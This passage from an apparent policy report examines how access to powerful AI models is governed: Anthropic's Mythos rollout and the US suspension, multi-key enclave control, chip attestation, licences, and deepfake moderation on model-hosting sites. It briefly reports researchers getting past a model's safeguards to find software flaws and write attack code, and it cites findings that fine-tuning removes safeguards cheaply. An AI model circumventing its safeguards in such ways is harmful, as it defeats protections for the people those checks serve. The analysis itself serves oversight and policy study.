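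Anthropic chose the first trusted users itself. For the expansion announced in early June, it looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements. Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the members, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

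Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off both versions worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. They had used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

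In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a product, because no developer could yet prevent every such bypass and the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If those results are right, the order denied attackers very little, while defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

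On June 26 the government chose a new set of trusted users. An annex to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named more than 100 American institutions that could use Mythos 5, and their foreign employees could use it too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both versions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with officials on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, DW reported.

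| Date (2026) | Who chose | Criterion | Who got access | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Importance of the software they build or maintain | About 50 organisations | European institutions and most smaller defenders |
| Early June | Anthropic | Harm that an attack on their software could do | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Most smaller defenders |
| June 26 | Commerce Department | None published | More than 100 American institutions | Foreign partners, and everyone who had used Fable 5 |

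Unlike the government, Anthropic made its criterion public, though outsiders could not check how the company applied it. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said of the government's selection, "No one knows how these companies are picked," in a Reuters report that Hiru News carried as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. Anthropic said that the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure, which explains their eligibility but not why officials passed over others that do the same work.

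Access also gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. All the core partners in Project Glasswing were based in the United States, and Digital Watch warned that smaller vendors, public institutions and poorly funded open-source projects would be at a disadvantage. Leaving out the open-source projects is especially harmful because much of the world's critical infrastructure runs on software that volunteers maintain. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued for giving these maintainers access, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

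Europe was treated the most erratically. CEPA's opinion article *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* partly blames the European Union's AI Act for the EU's absence from the first group. Putting such a model on the European market would have brought testing duties and possible fines, and the EU had no trusted laboratory to examine it privately. This explanation is an inference about Anthropic's motives, and the company did offer the EU access in early June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost that access days later because of the American order. Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a crisis. Excluding them also leaves fewer independent judges for a scheme like the one Özcan and colleagues propose.

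Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. A shared scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, although the four companies named as drafters all sell AI products.

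By October, getting access looked more like a routine application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants need a paid account, so the program is still not open to everyone, but defenders no longer have to wait for an invitation.

### Requiring several key holders to agree

In the Mythos case, first a company and then a government could decide alone. A technical alternative would make it impossible for either to run a model without the other's consent. During the Biden administration the nonprofit OpenMined proposed such a system to the US government, in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read:

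1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which in theory nobody can extract without breaking it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this chip can unlock them.
3. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed the rules. This check is called attestation.
4. The software runs the model only if enough key holders have approved the use.

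In OpenMined's example, the developer, a national regulator and an ethics committee each hold a key, and any two of them can approve a use. The holders could approve a user or a type of work in advance, or leave routine cases to automatic checks, so they would not have to read every request.

Suppose there are five key holders and three must agree. Each of them wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful applications, and their mistakes are independent. A harmful application succeeds if three, four or all five make a mistake:

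- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 percent
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045 percent
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001 percent

The total is about 0.9 percent, less than a tenth of the error rate of one person deciding alone. Requiring more approvals would reduce it further, but would also block more legitimate users. If each holder also wrongly refuses 10 percent of legitimate applications, the results are:

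| Approvals needed | Harmful applications approved | Legitimate applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Adding key holders without raising the number of approvals required makes the system much weaker. OpenMined suggests that a country could let any two of millions of citizens approve a use, which would make a closed model feel open. With the same error rate, even 100 voters would give a harmful application a 99.97 percent chance of getting two approvals.

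The 0.9 percent also depends heavily on the holders making their mistakes independently. Suppose that in half of all cases the five holders rely on the same evidence, such as one safety report or one set of forged credentials, and so are all right or all wrong together. Each still makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, but the rate of wrong approvals rises to about 5.4 percent. If they always rely on the same evidence, it returns to 10 percent, and five holders are no better than one. This worry is realistic because the June order grew out of a single report by Amazon's researchers, and five agencies reading that report would not have formed independent opinions.

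A dishonest applicant could also apply repeatedly under different names. If the holders judge each attempt afresh, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is about 16 percent. Key holders would need to share records of refusals, though sharing too much else would make their judgements less independent.

Joint control protects against bad decisions much better than against theft, because anyone with a single leaked copy can run the model on an ordinary computer without approval. The most likely source of a leak is the developer, which trained the model and so probably had the weights before the enclave did. The other key holders must trust it to have deleted or secured every other copy.

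OpenMined acknowledged that nobody had built the complete system but thought one could be ready in two to three years. It also maintained that enclaves already performed about as well as ordinary chips. Gomes cites 2025 tests suggesting that this is not yet true for large models, since most enclaves run on general-purpose processors and AI chips were on average 12 times faster. A stricter method, which would keep both the model and the user's request encrypted throughout, is further from practical use. According to Casper and colleagues, it can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while frontier models have many billions.

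### Chips that report what they run

An enclave protects one model on one set of machines. Some researchers want to build similar checks into AI chips generally, so that a government or an international body could verify how people use the chips. The best-known design, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof case around the chip and add a second processor to enforce rules. A company could then prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a set amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. A group of countries could set the rules jointly, as with the five key holders.

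Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so a stolen copy would not work elsewhere. Chips would also have to check in periodically and would lose some abilities if they missed a deadline. A chip without an internet connection could hold a licence that its owner renews from time to time.

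The second rule would partly solve the problem of leaked copies, but only once most suitable chips enforce it. Chips already in use will last for years with few or no such checks. The rules also work much better for large training runs than for misuse. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that it would fall below any practical reporting threshold. Attestation can show which program a chip is running, but not whether the user is repairing a network or breaking into one.

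Verifying what chips are doing could considerably reduce privacy. A government with this ability may also be able to monitor research, cut off a company it dislikes or stop dissidents from running a model at home. Gomes cites earlier researchers who expect governments to extend such powers beyond their original purpose, as they often have with surveillance tools. Even friendly countries might refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off, especially after their experience with Mythos.

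Gomes therefore proposes that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, much as launching some nuclear weapons requires more than one person. Chips would record every enforcement action in a log that outsiders could audit, the rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body. These protections would help in countries with independent courts and a free press, but governments elsewhere could build the controls without them.

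### Safeguards that stay in the weights

If a safeguard survived fine-tuning, a developer could publish the weights and worry less about who had them. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found mostly discouraging results for safeguards added late in training. The inventors of these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a safeguard resists thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove it.

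Filtering the training data has worked better, because a model that was never trained on a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and that the models resisted thousands of steps of later training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

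Filtering seems to work when developers remove a broad area of science, but not when they target a narrow topic or try to instil a habit such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt to filter gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a filtered model can use information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the missing biology. Someone misusing the model would have to find the right text first, which might stop a novice but probably not an expert.

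Developers of open models rarely test for any of this. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. A tiered scheme could make those tests a condition of publication, and could also require testers to try the model with textbooks and internet search. For biology, a filtered model might then qualify for a more open tier. Hacking is a harder case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and researchers have yet to establish whether filtering can separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge.

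## Rules on use after release: licences and hosting sites

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still attach legal conditions to their use, and the sites that host the weights can add their own rules. A licence works only if somebody notices a violation and is willing to act on it. A hosting site can immediately delete the model, but only from its own servers.

### How a responsible AI licence works

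Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it and on what terms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed using that power to forbid harmful uses of AI. The result was the responsible AI licence, or RAIL. Its open form lets anyone use, modify and share a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, the open collaboration that trained BLOOM, wrote one of the best-known examples in 2022.

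Suppose a programmer fine-tunes BLOOM to draft letters for an insurance company and wants to publish the new version:

1. By using BLOOM, the programmer accepts its licence, including the list of forbidden uses.
2. The programmer may publish the new version, and even charge for it, but must put the same list into its terms as an enforceable condition.
3. Anyone who downloads the new version accepts the list in turn and must pass it on.
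4. Someone who breaks a condition may lose the right to use the model, and the licensor could sue.

BigScience also counts a model as a derivative if someone trains it on BLOOM's outputs to make it behave like BLOOM, so the list of prohibited uses formally applies to distilled models too.

Lists of forbidden uses differ between licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that puts ten clauses into every licence and offers 15 optional ones. People used it to write 308 licences in 14 months, and the most common type allowed only research use. The most popular clauses forbade deception, breaking the law and spreading malicious software.

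Some clauses are vague. BigScience's licence forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A strict reading would cover a lot of ordinary writing, such as harsh restaurant reviews.

### Meta's licence and the open-source objection

Meta's licence for its Llama models also lists forbidden uses, such as threats and bullying, but it protects Meta's business too. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Since Llama 3, people who share a modified version have had to include "Llama" in its name.

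| Licence | Limits on use | Main duty of someone who shares a modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience RAIL | A list of forbidden uses | Bind the next user to the same list |
| Llama licence | A list of forbidden uses, and special permission for the largest companies | Include Meta's licence and display "Built with Llama" |
| GNU General Public License (GPL) | None | Publish the source code under the same licence |
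| MIT or Apache licence | None | Keep the licence text and copyright notice |

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts the last two rows and rejects the first two. Its position rests on four freedoms that McDuff and colleagues list: to run software for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. Any ban on particular uses, however sensible, conflicts with the first freedom. The Initiative kept this principle in its 2024 definition of open-source AI.

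The refusal also has a practical reason. A large program may contain code from hundreds of authors, and if each of them forbade different uses, nobody could use it without checking hundreds of lists. This is less of a problem for AI models, since most programs use only a few. The dispute is also partly about the term "open source", because a developer can release a model under a RAIL without calling it that.

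*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members insisted on traditional open-source standards, while others welcomed any weights they could use. Members often chose open models to avoid the restrictions of closed ones. Unlike Ostrom's farmers, a community that formed partly to escape restrictions has little reason to report people who ignore a licence.

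### How many models carry use restrictions

RAILs spread quickly at first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that 0.54 percent of the model repositories on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence in September 2022. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that by January 2024 RAILs covered 24 percent of the 174,163 repositories that had any licence.

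The share of licensed models with RAILs may have fallen since then. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues found RAILs on 12.1 percent of almost 650,000 licensed models. That would be about 79,000 models, up from about 42,000, though the share is about half what it was. But the result depends on which licences are counted. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) used a category of AI-specific licences and found them on 19 percent of licensed models at around the same time.

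By either count, most models have no use restrictions. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5 percent of the licensed models in the 2025 count, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. About a million more models had no licence. Anyone who objects to a RAIL, for good or bad reasons, can usually find a similar model without one.

### How the terms disappear

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) depends on each person who shares or builds on a model passing on its list of banned uses, and few do. Jewitt and colleagues traced 362,424 links between models on Hugging Face and programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5 percent of them, the program's licence dropped a restriction that it should have kept. AI-specific licences were lost most often. Only about four in every 1,000 programs built on a model with such a licence kept a licence of that type.

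These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. Many programs contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where users can still read the original terms. The count also depends heavily on which rules researchers apply. The violation rate was 3.2 percent with a rule set from the European Union's licensing tool and 1.1 percent with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues rightly argue that those rule sets miss the special duties in AI licences, but courts have yet to settle how far those duties reach. Whatever the legal position, someone who downloads a program with a permissive label has no reason to suspect that the licence for the model inside it forbids certain uses.

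Licence terms also disappear when people adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive ones, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive and copyleft ones.

People often fail to meet even the simplest licence conditions. MIT and Apache licences require little more than copying a text file. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8 percent of 4,077 models with such licences lacked the licence text. When a model did include the proper notices, only 5.75 percent of the programs built on it kept them. Yet 74.2 percent of the programs had complete licence paperwork for their own code, so programmers evidently know how to follow a licence, but many don't do so for models.

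### What the GPL's enforcers achieved

RAILs borrowed from the GPL the idea of passing licence terms downstream. Anyone who distributes a modified GPL program must offer its source code under the same licence, a requirement called copyleft. The GPL has a long record in court, and most of those who sued over violations were volunteer programmers and the nonprofits that represented them.

Harald Welte, a Linux developer, won an early case in 2004, when a Munich court barred the router maker Sitecom from distributing his code until it followed the licence. In the United States, two developers of a small toolkit called BusyBox sued Monsoon Multimedia in 2007, and the company settled within weeks. Later BusyBox suits named Verizon, Best Buy and Samsung. Most defendants settled, but Westinghouse Digital stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a judge ordered it to pay $90,000 in damages and hand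 over its remaining infringing televisions. The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in 2008, and under the settlement Cisco appointed someone to oversee compliance and made a donation.

Not every lawsuit succeeded. Christoph Hellwig, another Linux developer, lost his case against VMware in Germany because he could not show precisely which of the disputed code was protected and in use. Still, the lawsuits established that the licence had legal force, and companies had good reason to settle because complying usually only meant publishing some code.

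Use restrictions are much harder to enforce. Welte could buy a router and examine its software, but a licensor cannot see what someone types into a model at home. McDuff and colleagues note that software can detect which model a program contains, but not whether anyone is using that model for a forbidden purpose. The defendants in GPL cases were also companies with addresses and products in shops, while many people who make abusive images are anonymous. The person in the image usually has no rights under the licence, so the developer would have to sue on a stranger's behalf.

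Licences for model weights have a weaker legal basis than those for open-source software. American courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright law, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since software sets their values during training. If copyright doesn't apply, a licensor would have to rely on contract law, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

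The GPL's record also suggests a limit to what enforcement can achieve. In the 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues, 25.3 percent of programs built on copyleft models kept a copyleft licence, about 60 times the rate for AI-specific licences, but the other three-quarters dropped the terms.

### What a hosting site can do

A licence can be useful without a lawsuit if it gives a hosting site grounds to act. Gorwa and Veale describe a removal in which Hugging Face's staff cited a section of the licence of the underlying project. Sites have four main tools:

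- Reporting: users flag a model, and staff review it.
- Gating: the site offers a model only through gated access.
- Labelling: a tag such as Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" warns users about the content.
- Removal: staff block access to the model or delete it.

Hugging Face tried several of these measures in 2022 with GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He then let bots running the model post more than 30,000 messages on the board, and put the weights on Hugging Face.

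Hugging Face first switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser, but left the file available because Kilcher had included clear warnings. After researchers objected, it blocked downloads too, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. Removing the model could not have prevented the bots' posts, since Kilcher ran the bots without the site. Hugging Face could only affect how easily other people repeated the experiment.

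Removal can also silence legitimate speech. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face took down two models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one in 2022 and one in 2023. The second had "Winnie the Pooh", a common joke about Xi, in its name. Hugging Face publishes the removal requests it receives from governments and companies, which helps outsiders judge such decisions. But it redacted one record until journalists reported on it, and then restored only part of the record.

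### Civitai and models of real people

The best evidence on what hosting rules achieve concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, long prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the example images on the model's page were acceptable.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that by the end of 2024 Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Most of these models were small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that teach a larger image model to draw one person. Making a LoRA takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

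The three Oxford researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these were deepfake models, and 96 percent of them depicted women. Civitai had 1,884 and Hugging Face had 197. Hugging Face had the stricter rule, which forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents. But the two sites also attract different users, so the rule may not explain much of the gap. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of harm, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images.

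Civitai did enforce some rules well. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors. The company could evidently screen uploads when it chose to. But for a time it also ran a "bounty" system in which users offered rewards for models they wanted, including models for making deepfakes of adults. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) covers 4,847 bounty requests and finds that those for deepfakes came from relatively few users and mostly targeted female celebrities.

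### How payment firms changed the rules

Civitai tightened its content rules in spring 2025 under pressure from the companies that process its card payments. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which stopped serving the site in May. From May 23 users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency, Buzz, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

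The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company cited new American and European laws as part of the reason. In July, a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

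Payment firms succeeded where years of complaints had failed because losing card payments threatened the site's whole business. The models' creators did not depend on payments in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the celebrity models together had earned only about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model, so taking away that income would have deterred hardly anyone.

This is a clear example of private parties controlling a technology by withholding a service, but it is a poor model of accountable oversight. Neither the victims nor the site's users had a formal part in the decision. The April rules combined protections for real people with bans on fetishes that involve no real person. A payment firm acts to protect its own reputation, and nothing ensures that its concerns will match the harm.

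### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to copy them in that time. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Civitai removed all of the roughly 34,000 celebrity models counted the previous December, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The share that survived is probably higher, since people may have kept copies elsewhere. They also had good reason to save the most popular models first.

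Hugging Face's rules already prohibited many of the tools for making deepfake porn that it hosted, but the company acted slowly. When Transformer sent it a list of links for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of the models and left others. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of the models. A spokeswoman asked people to report violations, which leaves much of the searching to outsiders.

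In the most recent measurement, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised a harmful purpose. They found 23,947 as of May 2026, including 935 designed to depict real people. They counted as harmful any purpose that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, so many of the models produce only pornography or copyrighted cartoon characters. Their figure for real people is far below the Oxford count, but this does not prove that deepfake models have become rarer, because their keyword search would have missed many models with only a person's name in the title.

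Wang and colleagues also traced how models remain available after removal. The site CivArchive, which publishes no content rules, keeps descriptions of models and links to copies on other sites. They found 997 harmful models there that Civitai had removed but people could still download. Many models appeared on CivArchive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai announced its first new rules. On Civitai itself, the number of new harmful models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

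Still, a removed model is harder to reach. Users must know that an archive exists, find the right file and run it themselves or take it to another service. That probably stops some casual users, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, but does little to stop determined users. Nobody has measured how many people give up, though that number matters most for judging removal. Commercial services also make harmful models easier to use by running them for customers who have no suitable computer. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 matches for harmful models on two companies' services of this kind.

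The files that CivArchive linked to on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts, and many of their repositories held more than 100 files each. Hugging Face could therefore do a lot of damage to the archive by reviewing those accounts. Its present methods are badly suited to finding them, because 80 percent of the repositories had an empty description or none. Users who search by keyword would rarely come across these files, let alone report them.

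### Tools that run on the site's own servers

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, small applications that visitors use in a browser. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing Spaces, in one plain request without tricks, to make a clothed woman topless, and seven complied (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

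Senator Maggie Hassan summarised the other findings in a letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3 percent showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded the requests. Sexual requests made up 73 percent of the total, and more than 80 percent of those, or at least 58 percent of all requests, sought to undress or sexualise a person. Nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

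Hugging Face acknowledged a gap in safeguards but reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform. Spaces vary a great deal, and a single filter might not suit them all, but the site could find the worst applications without inspecting every image. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images, and it found Spaces that did. Hugging Face could run a similar test before listing an application. The company has less excuse for failing to control Spaces than downloaded models, because Spaces are easier to control.

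Stan reports that the European Union was close to banning apps that digitally undress people, but warns that such a ban could fail to cover general image editors on hosting sites.

### Shared tools for moderation

Many sites cannot afford to build good moderation systems. ROOST, a nonprofit whose founding members include Hugging Face, develops free ones. In October 2025 it helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges whether content breaks a site's rules. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes how each site supplies its own rules and the model explains its decisions.

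Staff at a small hosting site might write a rule in ordinary language, such as "no models of real people without their consent", and add a few examples. The software gives the model this rule together with the description of each new upload. The model returns a decision and its reasoning, and staff review the doubtful cases. If the rule produces bad results, they rewrite it without training anything.

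This would catch a model whose description names an actress, but not a file with no description, like most of those in the Hugging Face archive. The model doing the check handles only text, so sites would need other tools for images. One such tool, a free classifier that detects sexual images, was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, with 90.5 million downloads a month.

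In *Open Collaboration in Action*, Chang, Jernite and Shen argue for building such safety tools together and making them open and "community-governed", because no single model suits every site and safety staff at different companies too often work in isolation. Jernite leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, and Chang and Shen wrote with him for ROOST. In December 2025 the three brought 75 people together to try out the tools. One team built an assistant for handling appeals, and others tested how well the model worked in languages other than English.

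The argument is convincing when applied to the tools. Outsiders can look for mistakes in an open classifier, and a small site can use the same software as a large one. Release is also irreversible, which is an advantage here because no company can later take the tool away from sites that depend on it. Misusers can also study the classifier and practise getting past it, but a site can respond by changing its rules or adding a second check.

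But no one is obliged to use free tools. Hugging Face helped to found ROOST, yet more than seven months after the December event, nearly all the Spaces in the audit still lacked visible moderation. Transformer noted that Hugging Face executives had earlier written of deepfake pornography that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". When responsibility is spread that widely, each party can wait for another to act. Requiring every image-editing Space to run a filter would be less collaborative but would protect more people.

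Sharing decisions could help with models that move between sites. Wang and colleagues propose that sites exchange digital fingerprints of the files they remove. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Exact copies produce the same code, so another site can block them without opening them. This check would have caught many of the 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face unchanged. But it is easy to evade, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different code. Sites would also need tests of what a model does, like the one AI Forensics built for Spaces.

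A shared list would also spread mistakes. If one site wrongly removed a satirical model of a politician, every participating site might block it automatically, leaving its author with nowhere to host it. Sites could reduce this risk by sharing the reason for each removal and reviewing disputed cases themselves. Automatic blocking is easier to justify for sexual deepfakes of private individuals, because the harm is serious and legitimate uses are rare. CivArchive would probably not join, but the companies it relies on to store the files could use the list.

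## Finding and fixing flaws: the record of open-source software

A shared list of banned models would extend an existing habit among programmers. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in widely used software, competing companies often prepare repairs together before telling the public. Volunteers, companies and universities have maintained open-source software in this way for decades, with little direct state control, and supporters of open AI models often cite this record. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many of the largest open-source projects, argues in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". That is partly true of software, but a lot depends on who reads the code and who pays for the repairs.

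### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free program for compressing files, which many other products include:

1. The researcher writes privately to the program's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, and explains how to reproduce the flaw. If nobody answers, or many companies are affected, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.
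2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and obtain a CVE identifier for it, such as CVE-2014-0160. CVE is a public catalogue of flaws, and the number lets everyone check that they are discussing the same one.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes anything.
4. The maintainers write a patch and warn the organisations that distribute the program, so that they can prepare their own updates. Linux distributors share such warnings on a private mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy.
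5. On the agreed day, everyone publishes the patch and a description of the flaw.
6. Users install the update, and the researcher publishes the details and takes the credit.

The deadline gives the researcher some power over a company that would rather do nothing. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. If the patch arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days for users to install it. Nobody can fine a vendor that misses the deadline, but its customers will learn that it left them exposed.

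This pressure seems to work. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Open-source vendors were also faster than closed-source ones. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, and vendors fixed 93 percent of them. Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix a flaw, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The team chose which products to examine, so these averages aren't a fair ranking, but they show that volunteers and their corporate colleagues can keep up with large companies.

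A long embargo is risky because somebody else may find the same flaw. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* (2017) that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws they studied were rediscovered within a year. A RAND study of a different set of flaws put the figure below 6 percent.

Publishing a patch carries its own risk, because attackers can read it and work out what it repairs. In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson studied more than 4,000 security fixes in open-source projects and found that attackers who watched the public code could often get a head start of weeks or months. AI has made it much easier to work out flaws from patches, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox fixes showed. Maintainers now have less time between steps 5 and 6 than the designers of the process expected.

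This system depends partly on government funding. More than 400 organisations can issue CVE numbers, but the US government pays for the central CVE catalogue. In April 2025 its contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, came within a day of expiring before officials extended it.

### Do many readers find bugs?

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for open source: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read the code, somebody will quickly see what is wrong.

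Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software often takes years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects lasted more than four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found in 2009 that Linux kernel files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as other files. Those files may have been the most complicated, but the result still fits poorly with Eric Raymond's claim that bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people look at the code, since having more people work on a file did not make it safe.

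The record of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers systematically audit their code, is more encouraging. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that the rate at which people discovered its oldest flaws fell over seven and a half years, which suggests that fewer were left to find. Patient reading by people who know what to look for seems to help, though permission to read the code is not enough by itself.

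### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On the last day of 2011, one of its main developers added a feature that a German doctoral student had written. The feature let two computers check that their connection was still open by having one send a short message and the other send it back. The code did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever the server had stored next to them in memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

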